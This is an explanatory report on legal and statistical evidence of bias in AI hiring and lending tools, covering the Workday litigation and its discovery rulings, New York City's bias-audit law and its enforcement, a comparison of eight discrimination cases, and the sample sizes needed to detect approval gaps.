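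A hundred rejections prove little by themselves. *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (Dayton's BIN 1340, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs cite testimony that Workday's customers received more than 356 million applications in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers. That is about 7.6 offers per 100 applications. If every application had that chance of success, independently of the others, about one applicant in 2,700 would fail 100 times in a row. If the chance were 3%, about one in 20 would. Among so many applicants, some qualified people will be rejected many times in a row for ordinary reasons.

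The timing of the rejections is better evidence, but of automation rather than discrimination. Some came outside business hours and within an hour of his application. A simple rule, such as rejecting anyone without a required licence, could also produce a rejection that quickly.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of the complaint in January 2024. After Mobley added detail, she let the disparate impact claims proceed in July but dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she reasoned that the number and timing of the rejections, together with the alleged bias in the training data, made the disparate impact claims plausible.

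### When a vendor acts for the employer

Mobley had sued Workday, which made the software, rather than the employers that turned him down. In April 2024 the EEOC filed a brief supporting his argument that federal employment law could apply to Workday.

The laws cover an employer's agents as well as the employer. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, Lin accepted that Workday could be an agent if employers had handed over to it applicant screening they would otherwise do themselves. She rejected the separate theory that Workday was an employment agency. Mondaq notes that the agent ruling could expose other AI vendors to direct liability.

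The court ruled on Mobley's allegations, and Workday still disputes the facts. It says its customers choose which features to use and decide whom to reject, much as CoreLogic successfully argued about landlords in the CrimSAFE case. To win, the applicants will need evidence of how often recruiters followed Workday's recommendations.

In May 2025 Lin preliminarily certified the age claims as a collective action, which people have to choose to join. It covers people aged 40 or over who have applied since September 2020. At this stage the plaintiffs needed only a plausible case that a common policy had affected them all. In July she extended the collective to people screened with features from HiredScore, a company Workday had bought in 2024. More than 15,000 people had joined by November 2026.

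### The 2026 rulings on dismissal

Three more plaintiffs joined the suit, adding claims of sex discrimination and claims under California law. In March 2026 Lin again let the main disparate impact claims continue, according to Mealey's *Some AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Survive Dismissal Attempt* (2026).

Workday also argued that the ADEA allows disparate impact claims by employees but not by job applicants. Two federal appeals courts, neither of which covers California, have read the law that way. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that Lin disagreed and in July refused to let Workday appeal immediately. A higher court could still decide the question against the applicants, and the age claims of all 15,000 people depend on it.

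The next ruling came on 22 June. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that the California claims survived because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters in the state. Under California law, a vendor is directly liable for its own part in hiring, whether or not its customer is also liable.

Lin also allowed Jill Hughes to argue that hiring software could use signs of medical leave as a proxy for disability. But Lin struck a new theory that Workday was liable as an employer because it used the tools to hire its own staff.

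### The discovery order of 29 May 2026

None of these rulings established whether Workday's software produced a disparity. The applicants tried to find out through discovery, the process by which each side in a lawsuit can demand evidence before trial. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler decided the most important discovery disputes on 29 May 2026. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) describes her order in detail.

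The applicants wanted the data from Workday's own bias tests. Beeler ruled that the data was covered by attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications made to get legal advice. A lawyer's instruction to run a test would not have been enough on its own, but Workday had also said that its lawyers curated the data, that the tests were for legal advice rather than for running the business, and that it had not given the data to any regulator.

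The applicants had argued that privilege protects what a client tells its lawyers but not the underlying facts. Workday answered that the lawyers' work had shaped the data. Workday's answer is partly persuasive. A list of everyone who applied for a job is an ordinary business record, but a lawyer's choice of which applicants and groups to compare may reveal what the lawyer is worried about.

Workday mentioned in its public "AI Fact Sheet" that it tested for bias. The applicants argued that it could not advertise the tests and then hide the results, but Beeler held that mentioning the tests outside the lawsuit did not waive the privilege. Workday would have a weaker claim to the privilege if it told a jury that the tests showed its software was fair.

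A year earlier, the applicants had asked for the group labels, such as race, in the data Workday used to evaluate its models for bias. Beeler accepted Workday's statement that "no such data exists" (*Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). How the lawyers tested for bias is therefore unexplained. A bias test needs labels of some kind, so they presumably used another data set or estimated the labels.

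The second dispute concerned the records of people who had applied to Workday's customers. A party to a lawsuit must produce documents it possesses or controls, and control means a legal right to obtain them on demand. Workday's contract says the customer owns its data. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) adds that Workday stores each customer's data separately and may disclose it only in narrow circumstances, such as under a court order. Beeler held that the court-order exception did not give Workday control.

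The ruling is slightly circular, since Workday could release the data if a court ordered it to, and the court declined to order it partly because Workday had no right to the data without an order. The better argument for the ruling is that the records belong to employers, who may have their own objections to releasing them. Seyfarth's *Andy Scroggins Discusses Workday Dispute Signaling Shift in AI Bias Litigation* (2025) notes that Workday had suggested that the applicants subpoena those employers, but when the applicants did, some employers told them to ask Workday. Beeler urged the two sides to work out a solution.

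The applicants won the third dispute. Workday had to produce its EEO-1 reports, which count a company's employees each year by race, sex and type of job, along with documents for the federal office that checked contractors' compliance with employment rules. Workday hires with its own tools, so Beeler thought these records could show what Workday knew about possible disparities. Lin struck out the direct-employer theory three weeks later, but Beeler had also found the documents relevant under the agent theory.

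The EEO-1 reports are a poor substitute for the other two sets of data. They count employees, not applicants, and do not record age or disability. A company that attracts many Black applicants could have a balanced workforce even if its software rejects them at a higher rate than other applicants.

| Evidence | Who has it | What it could show | Beeler's ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias tests | Workday and its lawyers | Whether Workday found a disparity | Privileged |
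| Applicants' records and results | Employers, on Workday's servers | Whether one group advanced less often | Workday need not produce them |
| Workforce filings | Workday | Who works at Workday | Workday must produce them |

The applicants caused some of their own trouble. In a January 2026 order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, Lin wrote that the evidence strongly suggested their lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel" on discovery for seven months.

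### What the applicants could still prove

No later ruling appears to have changed the discovery order. In September, the applicants asked Lin to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability claims. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked her to break up the age collective. Lin will consider both filings at a hearing on 9 March 2027. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes them.

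According to Workday, the applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data from discovery did not include it, and gave no opinion on what had caused the rejections. Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI features scored the overwhelming majority of people in the collective. If Workday is right, the applicants will struggle to win their age claims, because winning requires more than the plausible account that allowed them to start the collective.

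An expert might be able to work around the missing ages by estimating them from graduation years. Someone who finished a first degree in 1990 is probably in their late fifties, though the estimate would be too low for people who went to college late.

Workday's other statistical argument is weaker. Workday says that people in the lawsuit report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. But people joined the lawsuit because employers had rejected or ignored them, so they would report these outcomes whether the features doubled older applicants' chances of rejection or had no effect. The comparison does show that a rejection through Workday's website is not proof that its AI was responsible.

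A fair comparison would include successful applicants and follow employers over time. Here is one with invented numbers, showing the share of applicants who advanced to an interview:

| | Under 40 | 40 and over | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers that switched the feature on, before | 20% | 18% | 2 points |
| The same employers, after | 20% | 12% | 8 points |
| Employers that never used it, earlier period | 20% | 18% | 2 points |
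| The same employers, later period | 20% | 17% | 3 points |

The gap grew by 6 points at employers that switched the feature on and by 1 point at the others. If the gap would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups, the feature added about 5 points. This calculation requires the dates when employers turned the feature on and records of all their applicants, but not the privileged tests or access to the model. The discovery order made the applicant records hard to get.

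### Treating an opaque model as one practice

If the applicants establish a gap, they must then tie it to a particular practice. Three Workday features are in dispute. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits the job, and Fetch finds past applicants a recruiter might want to consider. Workday says that two companies built them with different data and that each customer decides which to use.

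Congress anticipated part of this problem when it amended Title VII in 1991. Two years earlier, in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio*, the Supreme Court had required workers to show which specific practice caused a disparity. Congress kept that rule but added an exception. If the challenger demonstrates that the elements of a decision-making process are "not capable of separation for analysis", a court may treat the whole process as one practice. The official memorandum's example is height and weight requirements that together serve as a test of strength.

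The exception suits many machine-learning models. Suppose a model rejects people who have both a career break and a degree more than 20 years old, and this produces a 10-point gap between women and men. Removing either input would eliminate the whole gap, so an analyst who tested them one at a time would attribute 10 points to each, for a total of 20. There is no correct way to divide the gap between them, and the problem is much worse with hundreds of interacting inputs. Under the exception, the challenger could show that the model as a whole rejects more women, and the company would then have to justify the model.

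The challenger has to prove that the parts are inseparable, though, and a model that outsiders cannot read may still be separable. The company may be able to retrain it without a disputed input, as Relman Colfax did with Upstart's model. A court should not let a vendor refuse access and also insist that the applicants identify the input that caused the disparity, since only the vendor can provide that information.

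The exception is less useful to applicants who want to treat Workday's products as one process, because customers can switch the features on and off separately. The features' effects should therefore be separable if employers kept good records. The effect of a recruiter's decision should also be separable from that of the software's score if the employer saved the scores, since an analyst can then compare who advanced at each step. If the employer kept only the final decisions, the applicants have a better case for treating the software and the recruiter as one process.

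The older applicants, who are the largest group of plaintiffs, face a further obstacle because the 1991 exception is part of Title VII, which covers race and sex but not age. In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), the Supreme Court held that the stricter rule from *Wards Cove* still applies under the ADEA. The older applicants must therefore identify the specific practice that harmed them, although pointing to a single feature and its scores might be enough.

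### What an agency could obtain

Mobley waited almost 17 months for a ruling that let him pursue his claims, and then had to fight for each set of records. But the EEOC can subpoena records before it sues. In a race or sex case it needs a formal charge, which one of its own commissioners can file, and in an age case it can investigate without one. The Supreme Court held in *EEOC v. Shell Oil Co.* (1984) that the agency may demand almost anything that could help it assess the allegations.

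Such a subpoena could solve much of the problem of scattered records. The EEOC could ask Workday which employers used a feature and then demand those employers' applicant records. Private plaintiffs can subpoena employers too, but a federal agency has more leverage and can investigate an employer that refuses. This power is of little use to Mobley now, because the EEOC has ended its disparate-impact investigations.

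An EEOC subpoena does not override attorney-client privilege, so Workday could still withhold the bias tests. It would also have good reason not to volunteer them. The federal appeals court that covers California held in *In re Pacific Pictures* (2012) that companies lose the privilege against everyone else when they voluntarily give privileged documents to the government. If Workday had shown its tests to the EEOC to prove that its software was fair, Mobley's lawyers could have demanded them too.

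Federal banking regulators maintain that their examiners may see privileged documents, though some banks dispute that they can be forced to hand them over. Under federal law, a bank that gives privileged documents to its supervisor keeps the privilege against private plaintiffs. An examiner can therefore read a lender's bias tests, ask why it kept a model that failed them and order further tests, without any of this becoming public. No comparable law protects a hiring vendor that gives privileged documents to the EEOC.

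### Does privilege encourage companies to test?

Without privilege, a vendor that tests its model creates evidence that can be used against it, which discourages testing, as it does for lenders like Earnest. Privilege lets the vendor get frank advice about any gap it finds, and future applicants benefit if the vendor acts on that advice.

This is a reasonable argument, but privilege applies whether or not the company fixes anything. A vendor can learn that its software rejects older people more often, leave it unchanged and keep the result secret, while telling customers that it tests for bias. An employer reading Workday's fact sheet learns that tests took place but not whether the software passed.

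The conditions in Beeler's order also give companies a reason to choose the wrong kind of testing. An engineer who routinely checks each new version for gaps and uses the results to improve it is testing for a business purpose, so applicants could probably obtain those results. They are less likely to obtain the results of a test that lawyers design and keep to themselves, so Maatman and colleagues advise companies to put bias testing under their lawyers' direction. The people who could repair the model may then never see the results.

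CDF Labor Law reminds employers that not testing is risky too. Courts and agencies may infer an adverse impact from missing records, and regular testing is the best way to catch a problem before somebody else does. Companies would therefore have some reason to test even without privilege, though nobody has measured how many would stop testing without it.

Credit law has a better compromise. Under ECOA, a lender can keep the results of some voluntary tests confidential, but only if it corrects any likely violation it finds. The protection covers tests that create new information, such as sending mystery shoppers to a branch, but not statistical analysis of existing loan files. Applying the same rule to hiring models would reward vendors for fixing problems instead of just for involving lawyers. Lawmakers can also require companies to publish audits, as New York City does.

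Privilege would do less harm if applicants could get the raw records and run their own tests, much as Massachusetts could still seek some of the facts behind Facebook's privileged investigation. But the applicants in Workday's case lost access on the same day to both the vendor's analysis and the only central store of data they could have used to repeat it. Beeler reminded both sides that even imperfect statistics have "at least some probative value". To produce any statistics for the employers that used Workday's features, the applicants may have to collect the records from one company at a time.

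## New York City's bias audit law for hiring tools

A court let Workday keep its bias tests secret because the company's lawyers had organized them, but New York City requires employers to publish some test results. Since 5 July 2023, the city's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain hiring software to commission an independent bias audit every year and post a summary on their websites, though the software does not have to pass. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* describes the law as one of the first in the world to require an independent bias audit of any algorithm.

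### Which tools the law covers, and who audits them

The law applies to tools for hiring and promotion that use machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, gave that phrase a narrow meaning. As DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains, a tool counts only if the employer does one of three things with its output:

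- relies on it alone;
- gives it more weight than any other criterion;
- uses it to overrule a conclusion based on human judgement or other factors.

An employer may not use a covered tool unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, according to DCWP's (2023) notice adopting its rules. The employer must also tell candidates about the tool. Candidates can ask for a different process, but the employer need not offer one unless another law, such as disability law, requires it. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

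The employer chooses and pays the auditor, who must have no financial stake in the company or the result, and no public body approves the choice. In the housing case, Meta also paid its reviewer, but the Justice Department had to consent to the selection. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the New York rules also let the auditor decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Most employers lease their software, so they and their auditors usually have no direct access to the vendor's model or training data, and the audit is mainly a calculation from records of which candidates advanced.

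### Calculating the ratios

The auditor works out selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | Applicants | Advanced | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 400 | 120 | 30% | 1.00 |
| White women | 400 | 120 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 100 | 25 | 25% | 0.83 |
| Black women | 100 | 20 | 20% | 0.67 |

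The ratio for Black women is 20/30, or 0.67. Combining race and sex is one of the law's strengths. If the auditor compared only the sexes, the rates would be 29% for men and 28% for women, and the ratio of 0.97 would not show this disparity.

When a tool returns a score instead of a yes or no, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants. This can hide a gap among the highest scorers. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 255 of the men and 245 of the women score above the median. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.96. But if the employer interviews only the top 100, and 65 of them are men, then 13% of men and 7% of women get an interview, a ratio of 0.54.

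### What the ratios cannot reveal

The table doesn't show whether the software caused the gap. Suppose the audit combined two jobs, and the software advanced 35% of applicants for the first and 10% for the second, regardless of sex or race. If 80% of white applicants and 40% of Black women applied for the first job, and the rest applied for the second, the software would advance 30% of white applicants (0.80 × 35% + 0.20 × 10%) and 20% of Black women (0.40 × 35% + 0.60 × 10%), the same rates as in the table. Recruiters could also have caused the gap if the employer counted applicants as "advanced" only when both the software and a recruiter approved them.

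Differences in qualifications might also explain the gap, as credit scores did in the earlier loan example. A good ratio can mislead too if it doesn't account for qualifications. Suppose 60% of women and 40% of men are qualified, and the software advances 30% of each sex, all of them qualified. The ratio is 1.00, but a qualified woman has a 50% chance of advancing, compared with 75% for a qualified man.

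The audit does not cover age or disability. A rule like iTutorGroup's, but with the same age limit for everyone, could leave all the audit's ratios unchanged. If 10% of each listed group were over the limit, and older applicants would otherwise have advanced as often as younger ones, the rule would lower every group's selection rate by a tenth. An audit like this could not help assess Derek Mobley's age and disability claims against Workday.

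The auditor may omit the impact ratio even for a listed group if it makes up less than 2% of the data. This makes sense when the group is a handful of people, but with 10,000 applicants the auditor could omit a group of 199, which is enough to detect a large gap. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes building software for these audits at the firm Eticas, and lists demographic inclusiveness and data reliability among the areas that need attention.

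### Searching for the audits

The law was meant to work partly through job seekers, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. A job seeker would learn that an employer used AI, read the audit and decide whether to apply. Employers would switch to less biased software to avoid losing candidates.

In the autumn of 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers with openings in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. Students often failed to find the documents after clicking through more than 15 pages, and none of the reports explained its figures well enough to help someone decide whether to apply.

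The sample was mostly companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops or restaurants. The students did not apply for jobs, so they would have missed notices that employers sent only to applicants.

These limits matter less than a problem with the law itself, which is that outsiders cannot tell why an employer has posted nothing. The employer might not use such software, might use it but believe the law doesn't apply, might still be looking for an auditor, or might have received a bad result and decided not to publish it. Only some of these employers are breaking the law. Wright and colleagues, who call this situation "null compliance", could count the employers that had complied but not those that had broken the law. When Consumer Reports wrote to the employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not cover them.

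### Letting employers decide whether the law applies

Whether the law covers a hiring tool depends on how the employer uses it, which usually only the employer knows. The law applies to a company that bases its interview decisions on a software score weighted at 40% and two recruiters' ratings weighted at 30% each. A second company that buys the same software but weights all three equally is not covered. If its recruiters give almost everyone the same rating, though, the software score will still determine who gets an interview.

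This discretion also affects which results the public sees. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the study's reports were below 0.80. Selective publication probably explains much of this pattern. In a companion study that Wright and colleagues cite, people who work in the audit industry said that many tools on the market, if not most, fall below the four-fifths threshold. Several audit firms also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it, and one employer had removed a report with low ratios for two groups before the students began. However, the auditors' impressions are not a measurement, and scoring against the median may have raised some of the published ratios.

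Employers have a financial reason not to publish their audit results. The penalty for one continuing violation is at most $547,500 a year, while a low published impact ratio could help rejected applicants win a far more expensive lawsuit. The EEOC has withdrawn from disparate-impact cases since the study, which has reduced that risk, but private plaintiffs can still sue.

### Pooling data across a vendor's customers

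An employer may use an audit that pools data from several of a vendor's customers, as long as the employer contributes its own data. Suppose ten employers each have 500 male and 500 female applicants. Nine of them advance 20% of both sexes, while the tenth advances 20% of men and 8% of women. Together they advance 1,000 of 5,000 men and 940 of 5,000 women. The pooled ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.94, which hides the tenth employer's ratio of 0.40.

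Pooling data from many workplaces is useful because an employer with ten female applicants cannot calculate a meaningful ratio alone, and pooled data are better for showing whether a product tends to disadvantage women. An employer with enough applicants could publish both its own ratio and the pooled one. But some employers posted the same report as their vendor, and the 18 audits in the Cornell study included only 13 different reports.

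### The Comptroller's audit of the city

The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local government, examined DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement system "ineffective" in a December 2025 report.

DCWP reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, explain that these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results.

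The difference between one and 17 is good evidence that the city's reviews were superficial, but weaker evidence about how many companies broke the law, because nobody had fully investigated the 17. The sample also came from lists of companies that had published audits, so it could not show how many others had failed to publish a required one.

DCWP's reviewers had not used the agency's enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (Mayuga, 2025), the commissioner told the City Council that DCWP was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law.

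DCWP relied mainly on complaints, and it received only two about hiring tools during the period, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026). When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. The hotline told one caller to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law. But lost calls cannot fully explain the low number, because even if the hotline also lost three-quarters of the real complaints, applicants would have made only about eight. More likely, few applicants knew that employers had used software to assess them or that the law existed.

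Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller later found that the law did allow such investigations but that the agency rarely conducted them.

### The city's reply and the changes in 2026

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The lack of evidence carries little weight, since the agency had barely looked for violations. DCWP accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route and track complaints properly, consult the technology office, monitor the annual audits, and use interviews and demonstrations of the software. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller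 had identified.

DCWP has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency also has more money, more staff and a new research division, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Levine's AI strategy emphasizes enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. The agency does not appear to have announced a penalty under Local Law 144 since the Comptroller's report.

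New York City Council's *NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026), a bill introduced in May, would create an AI oversight office inside DCWP with an online portal for complaints. The portal would prevent the mistakes made on the hotline, but applicants would still need to know that software had assessed them to file a complaint.

### A first step, or reassurance without evidence

Wright and colleagues strongly criticize the law's flaws but consider it a useful first step. They think it makes employers measure their results and ask what their tools do and whether they need them. One employer told the researchers it had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city. An employer that hides a bad audit still learns about the problem and may fix it. The law has also created work for auditors, and both the students and the Comptroller could check the published reports.

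The case against the law is that it makes hiring software look fairer than anyone has shown it to be. A job seeker who reads an impact ratio of 0.95 may reasonably conclude that the software is fair, even though the figure may be based on other employers' data, may not account for qualifications and may not cover age. Employers with worse results can avoid publishing them. Nobody can tell whether discrimination has fallen since the law took effect.

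An experiment with pollution audits in India supports the critics' worry about auditors who are chosen and paid by the companies they audit. Duflo and colleagues (2013), whom Wright and colleagues cite, assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings. These auditors were far less likely to report falsely that a factory met pollution limits than auditors whom the factories chose and paid. Pollution readings are easier to check than hiring data, but a city could assign and pay bias auditors in the same way.

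The evidence so far supports the critics. The published results don't show that New York's hiring software is fair, or even what share of it has been audited. The argument that the law is a first step is stronger if the city goes on to take another. Other laws already go further than disclosure. Illinois, for example, has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026 (Cunningham and Witt, 2026).

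Wright and colleagues propose that the law cover any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result. They also propose requiring employers to file their audits in one public register. DCWP could then compare the register with vendors' customer lists and ask employers missing from it for their audits.

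## What each kind of evidence and access can establish

The eight cases differ more in what investigators could see and who had to prove what than in how opaque the models were. The table has ten rows because two of the cases, on tenant screening and hiring software, involve two companies each.

| Case | What set it off | Evidence seen | Who held it | Standard of proof | Result | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
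| Apple Card | Complaints on Twitter | Data on nearly 400,000 applicants, documents, interviews | Goldman Sachs and Apple | The regulator's own judgement | Cleared | What the regression held constant |
| Upstart | Advocates' paired test | Loan data, a copy of the model, retrained versions | Upstart | Thresholds the monitor chose | Approval gap found, deadlock over the remedy | Size of the gap; whether the original model discriminated |
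| Earnest | Not disclosed | Policies, messages, the model's inputs | Earnest | None applied, because Earnest settled | $2.5 million settlement | How many people lost loans |
| Facebook housing ads | Press reports | Public menus and help pages, later totals for each ad | Facebook | Reasonable cause to bring a charge | Settlement with delivery targets | How skewed real housing ads had been |
| SafeRent | Refused renters | National credit-score figures | Public sources, while SafeRent kept its formula | A plausible claim | Settlement of about $2.3 million | Whether the score caused a racial gap |
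| CoreLogic | A refused applicant | Software settings, training materials, testimony | CoreLogic and the landlord | More likely than not, at trial | Company won | How often landlords accepted flagged applicants |
| Facebook job ads | Campaigners' test ads | Who saw the test ads | The campaigners | Facts supporting a presumption that Meta had to rebut | Two non-binding findings of discrimination | How skewed real job ads are |
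| iTutorGroup | An applicant's paired test | Two applications with different birth dates | The applicant | None applied, because the company settled | $365,000 settlement | Whether the law protected its tutors |
| Workday | Repeated rejections | Workforce filings and incomplete applicant data | Workday and its customers | A plausible claim, so far | Undecided | Whether there is a gap |
| New York City's audits | A yearly legal duty | Published impact ratios | Employers and vendors | None, since there is no pass mark | Few audits published | How many employers broke the law |

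The standards vary so much that the outcomes don't show which companies had fairer models. Nine test ads were enough for a finding against Meta in the Netherlands, while national credit figures only got the SafeRent renters past a motion to dismiss.

In most of these cases the company held the best evidence, so a regulator's legal powers mattered as much as its skill with statistics. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors about how American lenders test for discrimination. The EEOC mostly waits for complaints, while financial supervisors routinely examine lenders even when they suspect nothing. Participants said these examinations did more than lawsuits to make lenders test their models. The sample left out smaller lenders and state regulators, so it may describe the more diligent part of the industry. An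 agency can also easily withdraw its supervision. Before the CFPB rewrote Regulation B, it announced in a memo that it would not pursue bias assessments based solely on statistics.

### From a published summary to the right to retrain

A regulator has four questions to answer, and each kind of access helps with different ones.

| Access | Is there a gap? | Did the model cause it? | Is it justified? | Was there a better model? |
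|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published summary | Perhaps, if the company counted everyone | No | No | No |
| Black-box test | Only among the test cases | Yes, for the test cases | No | No |
| Outcome data | Yes | Partly | Partly, from the later records of accepted applicants | Rarely |
| Internal documents | Only if the company measured it | Sometimes | They contain the company's reasons | They show whether the company looked |
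| Running and retraining the model | Yes, with outcome data | Yes | Partly, with outcome data | Yes, if the search finds one |

A published summary can show a regulator where to look, but not whether a model is discriminatory or fair. New York's impact ratios can look acceptable when data from ten employers are pooled, even if one of them uses the software in a discriminatory way. They can also make a fair tool look discriminatory when the disparity comes from a difference between two jobs.

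A black-box test is much better at establishing cause, because the tester decides which inputs change. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that auditors should always have at least this much access. The same training data or procedure can produce many different models, whereas test outputs come from the model under investigation. If the tester changes the protected characteristic itself and the model follows a fixed rule, as with iTutorGroup's birth dates, the test can prove disparate treatment. It is much worse at showing that a model is fair, since a tester who varies only sex will miss discrimination by age. It can also make a fair model look discriminatory, for instance if the tester changes a graduation year and the model lawfully values recent training.

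Outcome data show how a system treats real people, so they matter most for a charge of disparate impact. If they show no gap large enough to matter before any controls, a regulator can usually stop there. If they do show one, the result depends on which inputs the regulator controls for, as in the earlier loan example. Controlling for a tainted input makes a discriminatory model look fair, and failing to control for a justified input makes a fair model look discriminatory.

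Internal documents, which *Access Denied* (2025) classes as "outside-the-box" access, are the best evidence of a company's intent, who set a rule and whether anybody tested it. CoreLogic won largely because of its settings and training materials, and Massachusetts built much of its case against Earnest on tests the lender had never run. But a model can be fair or discriminatory however careful the company's files are. Documents can therefore prove that a company meant to discriminate or neglected its duties, but they can't prove that its model is fair.

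A regulator with the right to run the model on real applications can change one input and count the people whose decisions change. Retraining the model can then produce the less discriminatory alternative that a disparate impact case may need. Combined with outcome data, these methods bring a regulator as close as possible to telling a discriminatory model from an opaque but fair one.

The answer still depends on how thoroughly someone searches for a fairer model. Most participants who described searches to Black and colleagues said their firms mainly removed one input at a time and retrained, and some thought this no longer worked for complex models. A few firms built thousands of candidates and chose the fairest one that performed within 1–2% of the original. If a weak search misses a fairer model, the original can be wrongly cleared. The original can also be wrongly faulted if a candidate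 looks just as accurate on old loans but does worse on new ones.

None of the eight cases depended on reading a model's code or weights. Upstart's monitor came closest, but it got its results by running and retraining a copy of the model. Earnest's inputs and CrimSAFE's settings mattered a great deal, but investigators could learn about both from documents and testimony. Investigators seldom obtained code, so these cases don't show that it is useless. Anyone who read iTutorGroup's code would probably have spotted the age limit at once. In a model with millions of parameters, though, an investigator would find only numbers and would have to run the model to learn what they do.

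### How many decisions a regulator needs

Suppose a lender approves 60% of white applicants and 57% of Black applicants. Among a million Black applicants, that three-point gap means 30,000 more refusals than if they were approved at the white rate.

To detect the gap, a regulator has to distinguish it from chance. Analysts commonly use a 5% significance level, so a model with no gap sets off a false alarm 5% of the time. They also aim for 80% power, so a real gap of the expected size sets off an alarm 80% of the time. To achieve both, the true gap must be about 2.8 times its standard error (1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the power). The number of people needed in each group is then

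n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.57 × 0.43) / (0.60 − 0.57)²

= 7.84 × 0.4851 / 0.0009 ≈ 4,200.

Detecting a larger gap takes far fewer applicants. If the lender approved 48% of Black applicants, which is four-fifths of the white rate, about 270 people per group would be enough. A gap of 1.5 points would take nearly 17,000 per group. Unequal group sizes also raise the total. If one applicant in ten is Black and the rest are white, detecting the three-point gap takes about 23,700 applications instead of 8,400.

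Even a well-designed test flags some fair models. Suppose a regulator tests 1,000 models, of which 100 have a three-point gap and 900 have none. The test flags 80 of the 100 and 45 of the 900, so more than a third of the 125 flagged models have no gap.

Testing more groups makes a false alarm more likely. An engineer told Black and colleagues that lenders have to consider a "2 by 7 matrix" of groups. Fourteen independent tests at the 5% level have a 51% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Dividing the 5% among the fourteen tests lowers that chance to about 5%, but raises the sample needed from 4,200 to about 7,600 per group.

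When the sample is too small, the result depends on who has the burden of proof. Suppose a regulator has 400 people per group and measures a gap of three points, with a margin of error of almost seven. If the regulator presumes that the model is fair, this is too little evidence to reject that presumption. If the lender must show that the gap is below five points, the lender fails on the same data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that a company presumed to comply has little reason to hand over more data. The paper also criticizes New York's rules, which call for enough data to make an audit "statistically significant". A test can find a statistically significant gap, but failing to find one does not show that there is no gap.

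### When the regulator has to estimate race

These calculations assume that the regulator knows everyone's race. If it relies on BISG, a larger sample doesn't remove the resulting error. Random mistakes shrink a gap, as in the Apple Card example, but BISG's mistakes depend partly on where people live, which is related to income and therefore to loan approval.

*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) uses simple examples to explain what happens. In the similar example below, which uses invented numbers, the analyst knows only where applicants live and the racial mix of each area.

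| | White applicants | Approved | Black applicants | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richer area | 70 | 56 (80%) | 30 | 21 (70%) |
| Poorer area | 30 | 18 (60%) | 70 | 35 (50%) |
| Total | 100 | 74 (74%) | 100 | 56 (56%) |

The true gap in approval rates is 18 points, and the impact ratio is 0.76. An analyst who assigns everyone their most likely race counts everyone in the richer area as white and everyone in the poorer area as Black. The approval rates become 77% and 53%, and the gap grows to 24 points, because the analyst has counted the Black applicants with the best chance of approval as white and the white applicants with the worst chance as Black.

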